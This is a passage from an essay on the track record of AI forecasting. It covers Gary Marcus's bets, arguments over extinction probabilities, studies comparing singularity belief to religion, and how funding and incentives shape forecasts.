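The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made more predictions with deadlines than most sceptics, so his record is easier to check. In 2024 he disputed Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million and that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't reply, and Marcus turned out to be right.

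At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include:

- following the plot of a new film or novel
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
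- converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- writing a book of Pulitzer quality or a screenplay of Oscar quality
- making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him, while Marcus needs to be only 9% sure. Marcus and Brundage therefore warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

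Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades this correct and suggests that AI could perhaps do one, reading comprehension. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved still looked to be "approximately zero". Zero is hard to defend, because AI systems were producing many machine-checked proofs by that autumn. However, the agreed test for converting proofs requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

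Marcus can also win the bet even if his expectations about AI are badly wrong. Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the Pulitzer book, the Oscar screenplay and the Nobel discovery. If AI does the other seven tasks perfectly but none of those three, Brundage loses, even though AI could by then do a great deal of office work.

Marcus was most wrong about mathematics. Taylor records Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called it "pure fantasy". AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

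"Pure fantasy" suggests a probability close to zero. If Marcus meant 2%, his Brier score is 0.96, and even 10% would give 0.81. A strict grader might say that Schmidt was two months late, counting from July 2025, or that a world-class mathematician also chooses good problems and builds theories, but Marcus's forecast would still be poor.

In October 2025 Marcus also argued that scaling, the improvement from using more data and computing power, had already begun to fade, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. As a forecast of slower progress, this failed within a year. Todd lists four sources of improvement: training on text, reinforcement learning, longer computation at the time of use, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. Marcus may have meant only the first, but he was arguing that AGI was not close, and the other three matter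 just as much to that claim.

Marcus responded more carefully to the new mathematics. OpenAI had released hundreds of results without describing the method or the failure rate. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or could work only where a computer can check the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz gives part of the missing information, reporting that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9%. It is still fair to ask whether the ability extends to subjects without checkable answers, but that doubt is much narrower than "pure fantasy".

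Marcus's successes were mostly against the boldest claims. Taylor found that most of the predictions for 2025 in a sample of public statements overestimated AI, and noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it. Todd's forecasters, who mostly came from panels and surveys, underestimated it. A sceptic who bets only against people like Musk can build a good record while expecting too little from AI.

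One forecaster in Taylor's sample gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than a 50% guess would have scored. But if the September solution holds up, the forecast missed by only about nine months, and the problem was solved decades before the median AI researcher expected.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the probability of catastrophe

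The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by Normal Tech in 2024. They question whether anyone can reliably estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They object to governments using such estimates, because governments have to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree.

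Normal Tech argues that a forecaster can justify a probability by induction, deduction or personal judgement. Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and the estimate is still useful even if the choice of drivers changes it by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Normal Tech objects that none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

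Deduction needs a reliable model. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a 2012 column in a computing magazine, calls a model validated when its results have consistently matched what happened. Models of asteroid impacts come close to this standard. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. No comparable model links today's AI systems to a catastrophe.

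That leaves judgement, which Normal Tech calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, even after months of argument, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor say the forecasters' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine an exact forecaster, who always states the true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the cautious forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003 (ε³/3, where ε is the 1% floor). Luck affects scores far more than this, and they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell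 the two apart.

The figure of a trillion depends on the forecasters answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and fewer than 100,000 would be enough. If every question is about an event with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A very large tournament could therefore detect people who exaggerate rare risks, but it couldn't show that skill at predicting bank failures or epidemics carries over to AI. The missing reference class is therefore the stronger part of their argument.

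They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster may choose a high figure to be safe. But a higher answer need not be an exaggeration. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 3.4%. A good scoring rule rewards the average, which is also the right figure for weighing costs and benefits.

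Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of test results and economic effects, provided the test measures something important. Metaculus forecasters gave human-machine parity by 2040 a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. When they reposted the essay in the autumn of 2026, Normal Tech added that Narayanan advises the panel of experts that makes monthly forecasts about AI.

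### Whether a decision needs a number

Defenders of these probabilities reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit of income and would halve the chance of a disaster costing 1,000 units. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, since 0.002 × ½ × 1,000 = 1. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance is lower, even if it never states a figure. Stating the figure lets others challenge it, whereas words such as "negligible" can hide large disagreements.

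In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader pointed out that someone who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident about that either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make the risk smaller.

The defenders' argument has limits too. The government in the example only has to decide whether the chance is above 0.2%, but showing that it needs an estimate doesn't make the available ones accurate. It also has to know what the estimate assumes. Another reader of the essay pointed out that people who give a probability of doom rarely say how hard they assume people will try to prevent it.

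*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that may help. AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand deaths up to the death of a tenth of humanity, and people can check the forecasts of smaller losses. The systems put the chance that AI will kill around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. As with asteroids, researchers might learn something about rare large events from frequent small ones, but only if both have similar causes. A thousand deaths from faulty medical software would be of little use in estimating the chance that an AI would seize power.

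### The sceptics' score

| Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: rule-following programs will not master everyday understanding | None | Right about those programs |
| Horgan, 2008: do not assume superintelligent cyborgs will come soon | "Soon" | Right, but AI surprised him |
| Marcus, 2024: no AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, 2025: no system will do more than four of the ten tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
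| Marcus, 2025: AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | About July 2026 | Wrong, at most a few months after the deadline |
| Marcus, 2025: scaling is fading | None | Wrong about progress overall |
| Marcus: AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will transform society over decades | "Decades" | Open, with no large economic effect so far |

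Theodore Modis gave more dates than any other sceptic, and most of those dates were wrong. The sceptics' failed predictions were mostly about what AI can do, while their claims about its effects have held up better. Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that computers would replace radiologists, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. However, the site also lists a Stanford study that found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in the fields AI affects most. This fall could have other causes and is compatible with stable employment overall, but a larger effect would probably appear first among entry-level workers.

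"Slow" also needs a deadline, because most advocates expected no large economic effect by 2026 either. The writer Freddie deBoer has gone further than most by offering Alexander a three-year bet in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. In the same post, he says he will take extreme claims seriously only when someone can show him the effects now. That rule protects him from hype, but anyone who followed it in 2025 would have learned about AI's progress in mathematics only after it happened.

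### Right about the method, wrong about the outcome

An event can still happen even if an argument for it is bad. Suppose someone gives human-level AI by 2030 a 10% chance, then hears Kurzweil's case for 2029 and finds it worthless. They should keep their estimate at 10%, because other routes to AI are still open. Sceptics often treat the failure of an argument as evidence against its conclusion. Horgan was right that nobody understood how the brain makes a mind, and Allen was right that nobody would soon copy a brain, but AI came by another route.

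Advocates can make the opposite mistake when events surprise the sceptics, by treating one success as proof that their own certainty was justified. If three people had put the chance of AI succeeding in mathematics at 99%, 60% and 5%, its success would be strong evidence against the 5% forecast, because the 99% forecast made it about 20 times as likely. But the 99% forecast made it only 1.65 times as likely as the 60% forecast did, so one success hardly distinguishes someone who was nearly certain from someone who thought the event likely. Showing that such certainty was justified takes many forecasts. Success in mathematics is also not the singularity, so Kurzweil's confidence about 2045 needs separate support.

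The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), describes his position as the sceptical one of 2006 updated for late 2026. He asks whether, twenty years ago, he would have agreed that the news of recent weeks looked like the start of a singularity. He answers yes, though he notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Using the standard he would have accepted in 2006 prevents him from changing it later, although "looks like the start" is still a loose test.

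The economist Bryan Caplan changed his mind less. In Bet On It's *AGI Doom AMA*, he admits that AI has advanced faster than he expected, and so he considers an AI catastrophe more likely than he did decades ago. His estimate of an AI utopia has risen by the same multiple, and he still thinks any particular extreme outcome is unlikely. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of advanced AI from 10% to 50%, but leaves the chance of disaster given such an AI at 2%, the overall chance of disaster rises from 0.2% to 1%. The surprise in mathematics is a good reason to change the estimate for advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to change the 2%.

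## Studies of belief and community among advocates

Horgan is one of many sceptics who have compared belief in the singularity to a religion. Scholars of religion and communication have examined the comparison by reading advocates' books, visiting their institutions and collecting posts from online forums.

### Geraci's four criteria

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, argues that the most widely read predictions of a singularity follow a pattern found in ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. He calls the pattern Apocalyptic AI and finds it above all in the work of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises it as four beliefs.

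| Belief | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The world is divided in two | Good against evil | Mind against body, software against hardware |
| People are alienated from the present world | Good people suffer under evil forces | Biological minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new world is close | God's kingdom, free of evil | A world of computation with vastly intelligent machines |
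| People will enter it in new bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines |

Geraci draws mainly on four popular books published between 1988 and 2005, two by Hans Moravec and two by Ray Kurzweil. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying, and both men wrote that powerful enough computers could bring back the dead by simulating them.

The pattern fits these books closely, partly because Geraci chose writers who look forward to leaving the body. Even so, Kevin Warwick, one of the lesser authors he adds, expects people to keep their bodies and put computers in their brains. The pattern fits other advocates less well. Vinge's 1993 essay and AI 2027 both describe a new world that is close, but neither promises that people will live to enjoy it.

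Geraci also tried to find out how far the ideas had spread. In a survey of robotics hobbyists, which he advertised on robots.net and elsewhere, 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. He doesn't say how many people answered, and those who had read such a book did not necessarily believe it. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He accepts that robotics research in the West does not depend on these claims.

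His boldest claim is that these beliefs result from the influence of Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. He compares this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers on robots could draw on religion without promising an escape from the body. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison makes a religious cause plausible without establishing it.

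Other scholars propose different causes. Geraci and Robinson introduce a paper by Syed Mustafa Ali, who objects that Geraci leaves out race and colonialism, and one by the anthropologist Beth Singler, who traces both the hopes and the fears about AI to anxiety. The sociologist Cecilia Calheiros emphasises a more recent source, the meeting of cybernetics (the study of feedback in machines and living things) with the Californian counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s. In her account, some people hoped that the internet would join its users spiritually as well as technically, in a "global consciousness" that would be the next step in evolution. The transhumanist hope of moving the human spirit into a machine has the same origins. Calheiros's evidence is what people said and wrote, so it can show where an idea came from but not how many engineers hold it or whether it affects the dates they predict.

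### What Singularity University taught

Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, would be a good place to study whether such beliefs are passed on, but there is little research on it. In *La Singularity University*, a master's dissertation at Sorbonne University, Boët (2019) analyses the words and pictures on the school's website, blog, news site and members' network, and finds a "technological religiosity" in them. On the home page, the school promised to prepare the world's leaders for the future, above a picture of the Earth from space. Elsewhere on the site, it warned companies that leading brands might disappear, then offered courses to give managers the right "mindset".

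Some of his readings are strained. He sees Zen Buddhism in the phrase "transformational journey", which could come from almost any management course. The site's list of qualities that make an "exponential leader" is more telling. One is to be a futurist, someone who boldly and optimistically imagines a future that "will arrive much sooner than expected". A student who concluded from the evidence that the future would arrive later than expected would not fit that description, so the list would have pushed the forecasts of students who took it seriously towards early dates.

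Nobody has shown that they took it seriously. Boët's stated method includes no interviews, so his evidence covers what the school advertised, not what its 41,352 registered members believed. Geraci describes a *Popular Science* article, published soon after the first graduate course, which denied that the participants were cultish and called them "stunningly sane brainiacs out to change the world". The school had chosen those 40 students from more than 1,200 applicants. Their nine-week course covered ten fields, including energy, law and finance, although Kurzweil's books were among the textbooks.

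### Prayers to a chatbot

In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious ideas about AI among ordinary internet users. They searched six Reddit forums, including r/singularity and r/Christianity, for phrases such as "worship AI", "pray to AI" and "Singularity is near". They gathered 2,051 texts from the top-ranked posts and their comments. They then used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual points from the texts and merge similar points into 29 groups.

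Chereș and colleagues found people who described the singularity as the end times, hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, or consulted ChatGPT like an oracle. Some Christians feared that joining brains to AI would produce the Antichrist. The researchers conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI.

The study cannot show how common such beliefs are, because it selected threads that contain this kind of language. A model asked for religious points will also tend to supply them, and here it supplied nearly four per text. One of the search phrases for prayer and ritual was "I talk to ChatGPT every day", which a programmer who uses it to fix bugs might also write. Some of the posts are jokes, such as one from a user who stays polite to AI so that it will spare them in the revolution, and others come from people who think AI is evil rather than from advocates.

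A random sample of posts, graded by people who did not know the study's purpose, would give a better estimate. Still, a few people do mean it literally. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a short-lived church, Way of the Future, to promote a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence".

### The flood that did not come

The most famous study of believers whose predicted date has passed is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

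Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. Persuading others would make the belief feel safer. Writers have used the story ever since to explain why failed predictions don't discourage believers.

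In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly argues that most of the book is untrue. He read Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, nobody published it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

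Riecken also helped cause the behavior he was there to observe. The group treated him as a spiritual figure and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as support for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

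The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings.

Kelly has strong evidence about what the group and the researchers did, but weaker evidence about what people believed afterwards. He found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever recanted. He infers that they had given up the prophecy from the fact that they stopped mentioning it in public, but they might have stopped out of embarrassment. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly anticipates this point in his paper. Festinger and his colleagues were studying belief in one particular prophecy,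 so a general belief in aliens does not show that belief in the prophecy survived.

The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this case. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, replying to similar criticism in Psychology Today, say that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger, and that many later experiments support the theory. But the story of Martin's group is no longer evidence that a missed date makes believers more fervent. Later studies of religious groups also give little support to that idea. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose recruiting didn't surge after its prophecy failed, and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm.

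### After a missed date

Martin's followers tried several responses within a few weeks, and people who make forecasts about AI have used most of them too.

| Response | Martin's group | Forecasts about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret the prediction | Laughead suggested that their spirits had been lifted | Kurzweil said he had never claimed that displays in eyeglasses would be common |
| Move the date | They waited for the aliens again on Christmas Eve | The authors of AI 2027 moved their dates later, then earlier |
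| Claim success or partial success | Their light had prevented the flood | Kurzweil counted predictions that had not yet come true as "essentially correct" |
| Leave | Some walked out before the final deadline | Few records |

Sceptics also reinterpret their predictions, as Dreyfus did after he lost to a chess program. Some responses on the list are reasonable. A forecaster who learns something new should move a date, as AI 2027 did. By contrast, no observation could have counted against Martin's reinterpretation, because a world with no flood looks the same whether God called the flood off or never planned one.

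The last row of the table has a gap because people who stop believing are hard to find. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that this difficulty misled earlier scholars into concluding that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. In the case studies he reviewed, the group most often ended.

Suppose 100 groups make prophecies that fail, and 30 of the groups survive. If scholars find 24 of the 30 survivors but only 7 of the 70 groups that dissolved, 77% of the groups they study will have survived, compared with 30% of all the groups. Scholars may also count groups as survivors that did not last. An influential 1985 review used five groups as examples of survival. Kelly reports that two of them fell apart at once, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another cannot be verified.

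Studies of singularity advocates are open to the same error. Someone who read Kurzweil in 2005 and lost interest by 2015 won't write a book about the singularity or post on r/singularity. A researcher who relies on those sources will find the people who stayed, and may conclude that missed dates have no effect on belief. None of the studies described here followed the same advocates before and after a missed date. Researchers could do this with Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, if they interview his readers beforehand.

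Kelly also found that groups do better after a failed prophecy when it came from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it came from one person's revelations. Members can then decide that they misread the text and read it again. Growth data might play the same role for advocates of the singularity, who can keep the growth curve and fit a new date to it when the old one fails. If so, belief in the singularity could survive many missed dates whether or not it is true, and outsiders could not treat its survival as evidence either way.

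### The argument from resemblance

Geraci writes that promises of immortality, plausible or not, shape public discussion of robots. He does not argue, as sceptics often do, that the resemblance to religion is evidence that the singularity will not happen.

The resemblance between singularity predictions and religion counts against a singularity only to the extent that it is more likely if the predictions are false. People have always wanted to avoid death, so some would probably write about AI in religious terms even if it really were about to transform the world. Witnesses of the first atomic explosion also used religious language, and the bomb was real. With invented numbers for illustration, someone might give a singularity this century a 20% chance, and put the chance of religious-sounding books at 80% if no singularity is coming and 60% if one is. Learning that such books exist should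 lower that person's estimate only to 16%.

The resemblance is a stronger objection to arguments from popularity. If the same person had raised their estimate from 20% to 50% because so many clever people believed in the singularity, and then learned that most of them believed in it because they hoped to live forever, those people's belief would no longer be evidence. The estimate should then return to 20%, but not fall to zero.

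Some advocates reject the comparison with religion. Geraci notes that transhumanist groups, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits, generally call themselves philosophical or scientific. Kurzweil, by contrast, has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Geraci classes the groups as religious under a definition that covers any attempt to work out what it means to be human by comparison with what is above and below us. That definition is broad enough to include much philosophy, so one can infer little from the label about how reliable the groups' forecasts are.

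A better reply is that advocates offer a mechanism and evidence that others can check. Anyone can look up the price of computing, whereas Martin had only her messages. This is a real difference, but it doesn't make the forecast right, since Henry Adams also had a mechanism and good data on coal, and his forecast failed.

Skeptics can have motives too. A person whose religion teaches that only God can create a mind has a reason to doubt that machines will ever think, and some users of r/Christianity see AI as a false idol. These motives don't prove the skeptics wrong, just as a fear of death doesn't prove Kurzweil wrong.

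The resemblance is more useful for predicting how forecasters behave. For example, if advocates' hope of being saved determines the dates they predict, older advocates should predict earlier dates, as the Maes–Garreau law says. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of this.

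## How money, rivalry and publicity affect forecasts

A company that predicts a breakthrough within five years is often trying to raise the money to produce it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how predictions attract investment, staff and allies, whether or not the predictions come true. They founded the Expectations Network in 2002, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced the subject to readers of a technology management journal.

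Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but its developers have to keep their investors. According to the Expectations Network, new fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology often rely on visionary claims, and the early hype often far exceeds the results. Brown describes quick swings between hype and disappointment in biotechnology. AI since 2022 fits this view poorly, because most forecasters in surveys and on panels underestimated it.

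### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into an obligation. Researchers announce that something is possible and worth having. Laboratories, companies and ministries add the goal to their agendas if funders and colleagues agree. The researchers then have to deliver what they had only called possible, and firms that ignore the goal have to explain why. The researchers also receive money and staff, which gives them time to work without a product to sell. Funders later compare the results with the promise, and researchers often respond to a shortfall by making a new promise.

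Van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* distinguishes formal foresight studies from the expectations that circulate informally in science and technology. An informal expectation is enough to start the cycle even if people don't believe it, because a manager who privately doubts a promise must still act on it if rivals and customers are planning around it.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another ten years. By 1994 the American chip industry was using the trend as the baseline for an official roadmap. A chipmaker needs new lenses, chemicals and design software from different suppliers at the same time, and the roadmap gave those suppliers a shared schedule.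 Sarma and colleagues, citing a later dissertation, quote Moore as calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since everyone knew that a company that did not keep pace would fall behind.

Keeping up with Moore's law took more and more work. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry therefore had to increase its research effort by about 7% a year just to keep progress steady, and a shared target gave it a reason to do so.

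The target cannot explain the whole trend, however. According to Kurzweil's data, computing power per dollar was already doubling every two or three years before Moore's law was proposed in 1965. The roadmap probably made progress more regular and helped it last longer, but smaller transistors also had to be physically possible.

AI companies' forecasts about their own products are partly plans. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and that goal guides its staff's work and its suppliers' expectations. The forecast is more likely to come true than an outsider's guess of the same date, because the company is paying people to achieve it. But without set criteria for what counts as an AI researcher, the company could also claim to have met its deadline with a weaker system.

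Geraci doubted that prophecy does much to bring about the future it describes. In an essay from about 2018 for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, he compares writing about the future with building it. Hans Moravec wrote books about the future, then joined a company that made warehouse robots, and once told Geraci he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. Geraci thought the future Moravec described looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That is still a fair judgement about mind uploading, but machines have become far more capable since he wrote.

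Books may have more influence through their readers. Fisher and Severini note that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The two men helped found OpenAI in 2015, though they might have done so without the book.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that trust in a technology varies with people's distance from the work, and he used the guidance systems of nuclear missiles as an example. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures. Officials who were committed to the missiles but did not make the measurements trusted the figures more. Opponents, including people who preferred bombers, trusted them least. The trough in the title is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, where uncertainty starts high for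 the engineers, falls for the committed officials and rises again for the opponents.

Forecasts of AI don't show this pattern, because confidence in rapid progress seems to fall steadily with distance from the companies developing AI. Heads of those companies expect faster progress than outside experts do, and the experts expect faster progress than the public does.

One reason may be that MacKenzie's engineers were judging an existing machine, while AI developers are forecasting future ones. An engineer can distrust this year's model and still expect next year's to be much better. AI companies also attract people who believe in the technology, whereas a person can work on a missile's gyroscopes without thinking the missile is accurate.

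The trough may also be too simple. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed people who build computer models of the climate. She found it hard to separate makers from users, partly because people in several places contribute to the same model. She also found that the makers were sometimes less able than some users to see a model's shortcomings.

Staff at AI companies are in a similar position, because they use their current models to build the next ones. People can misjudge a tool even if they use it every day. In an early 2025 METR trial, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but users can still be wrong about how much time they save.

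The certainty trough describes how confident different groups are, not how accurate they are. The confident insiders have recently been more accurate about AI's abilities than most outsiders.

### The institutions of AI safety

Many AI forecasters belong to the field of AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call this field an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

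They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student takes a job building language models, reads safety papers from the same forums in the evening, and then notices that the community is influencing governments and the press. Forecasts could strengthen this loop. A short timeline makes the work seem urgent, which attracts recruits and grants, and some recruits go on to make forecasts. But to show that this biases the forecasts, researchers would have to compare people's timelines before and after they joined.

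Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, discussed the research in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said that philanthropies and technology billionaires fund the AI safety community well, and that its members post research on forums without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly. She found most of her interviewees earnest, and many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas and be taken seriously.

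The team began with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Starting from one funder's grants was a sensible way to find organisations, but it favours people who share that funder, so it is a poor way to learn how many AI forecasters have no connection to the community.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn of a "monoculture" that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that people worried about AI escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

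The history of one mistake makes the contrast with formal research less clear. In 2016 Katja Grace, who belongs to the same community as Armstrong and Sotala, reported the error behind their finding about experts. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the finding in 2026, in a report that had been through quality checks at RAND, a respected institution outside that community. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and human researchers were supposed to check the facts.

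### How independent the forecasters are

The summary of the same RAND report treats the main forecasting methods as independent. This is inconsistent with a later chapter, where Sarma and colleagues give the more defensible warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong in the same direction.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI and published Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might improve. It also employed Karnofsky and Muehlhauser when they reviewed the record of past futurists. The Forecasting Research Institute says in one of its reports that its research would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy's support. A reader who consulted a model, a forecasting study and a review of track records could therefore be reading three works funded by the same organisation.

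The funder does not appear to have dictated the results. Muehlhauser accused the forecasters of 1967 of extreme overconfidence, and the Institute's superforecasters estimated a much lower risk of extinction than people worried about AI usually do. A funder may influence researchers' choice of questions more than their answers.

Investment is another signal that is less independent of forecasts than it looks. Sarma and colleagues rate it highly because investors are risking their own money on informed bets, but they also say optimistic forecasts attract funding. If investors bought shares in AI companies because they had read AI 2027, their spending reflects that forecast and should not count as further evidence for it. It is separate evidence only if the investors also looked at something else, such as customers' orders.

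Companies can also influence the tests that forecasters try to predict. Sarma and colleagues, citing an account by Epoch AI, report that OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This arrangement was a good reason to doubt the score, but by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that nobody had proved before, so the improvement in mathematics was real.

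In another case the doubts were justified. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but released a substantially different model.

Prizes can distort forecasts even when nobody has a product to sell. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that tournaments on Metaculus paid only the top few forecasters, which rewarded entrants for exaggerating and for withholding useful information.

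| Forecast, if the other 99 entrants say 60% | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 1% (a tie among 100) |
| 95% | 0.36 | 60% |

The exaggerated forecast has a worse expected score but a far better chance of winning. The advantage shrinks when there are many questions, but a forecaster who needs to finish near the top still has a reason to take risks. Publicity may work in a similar way. If newspapers later mention only the boldest prediction that came true, advocates and sceptics who want attention both have a reason to make bold predictions.

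### The race to be first

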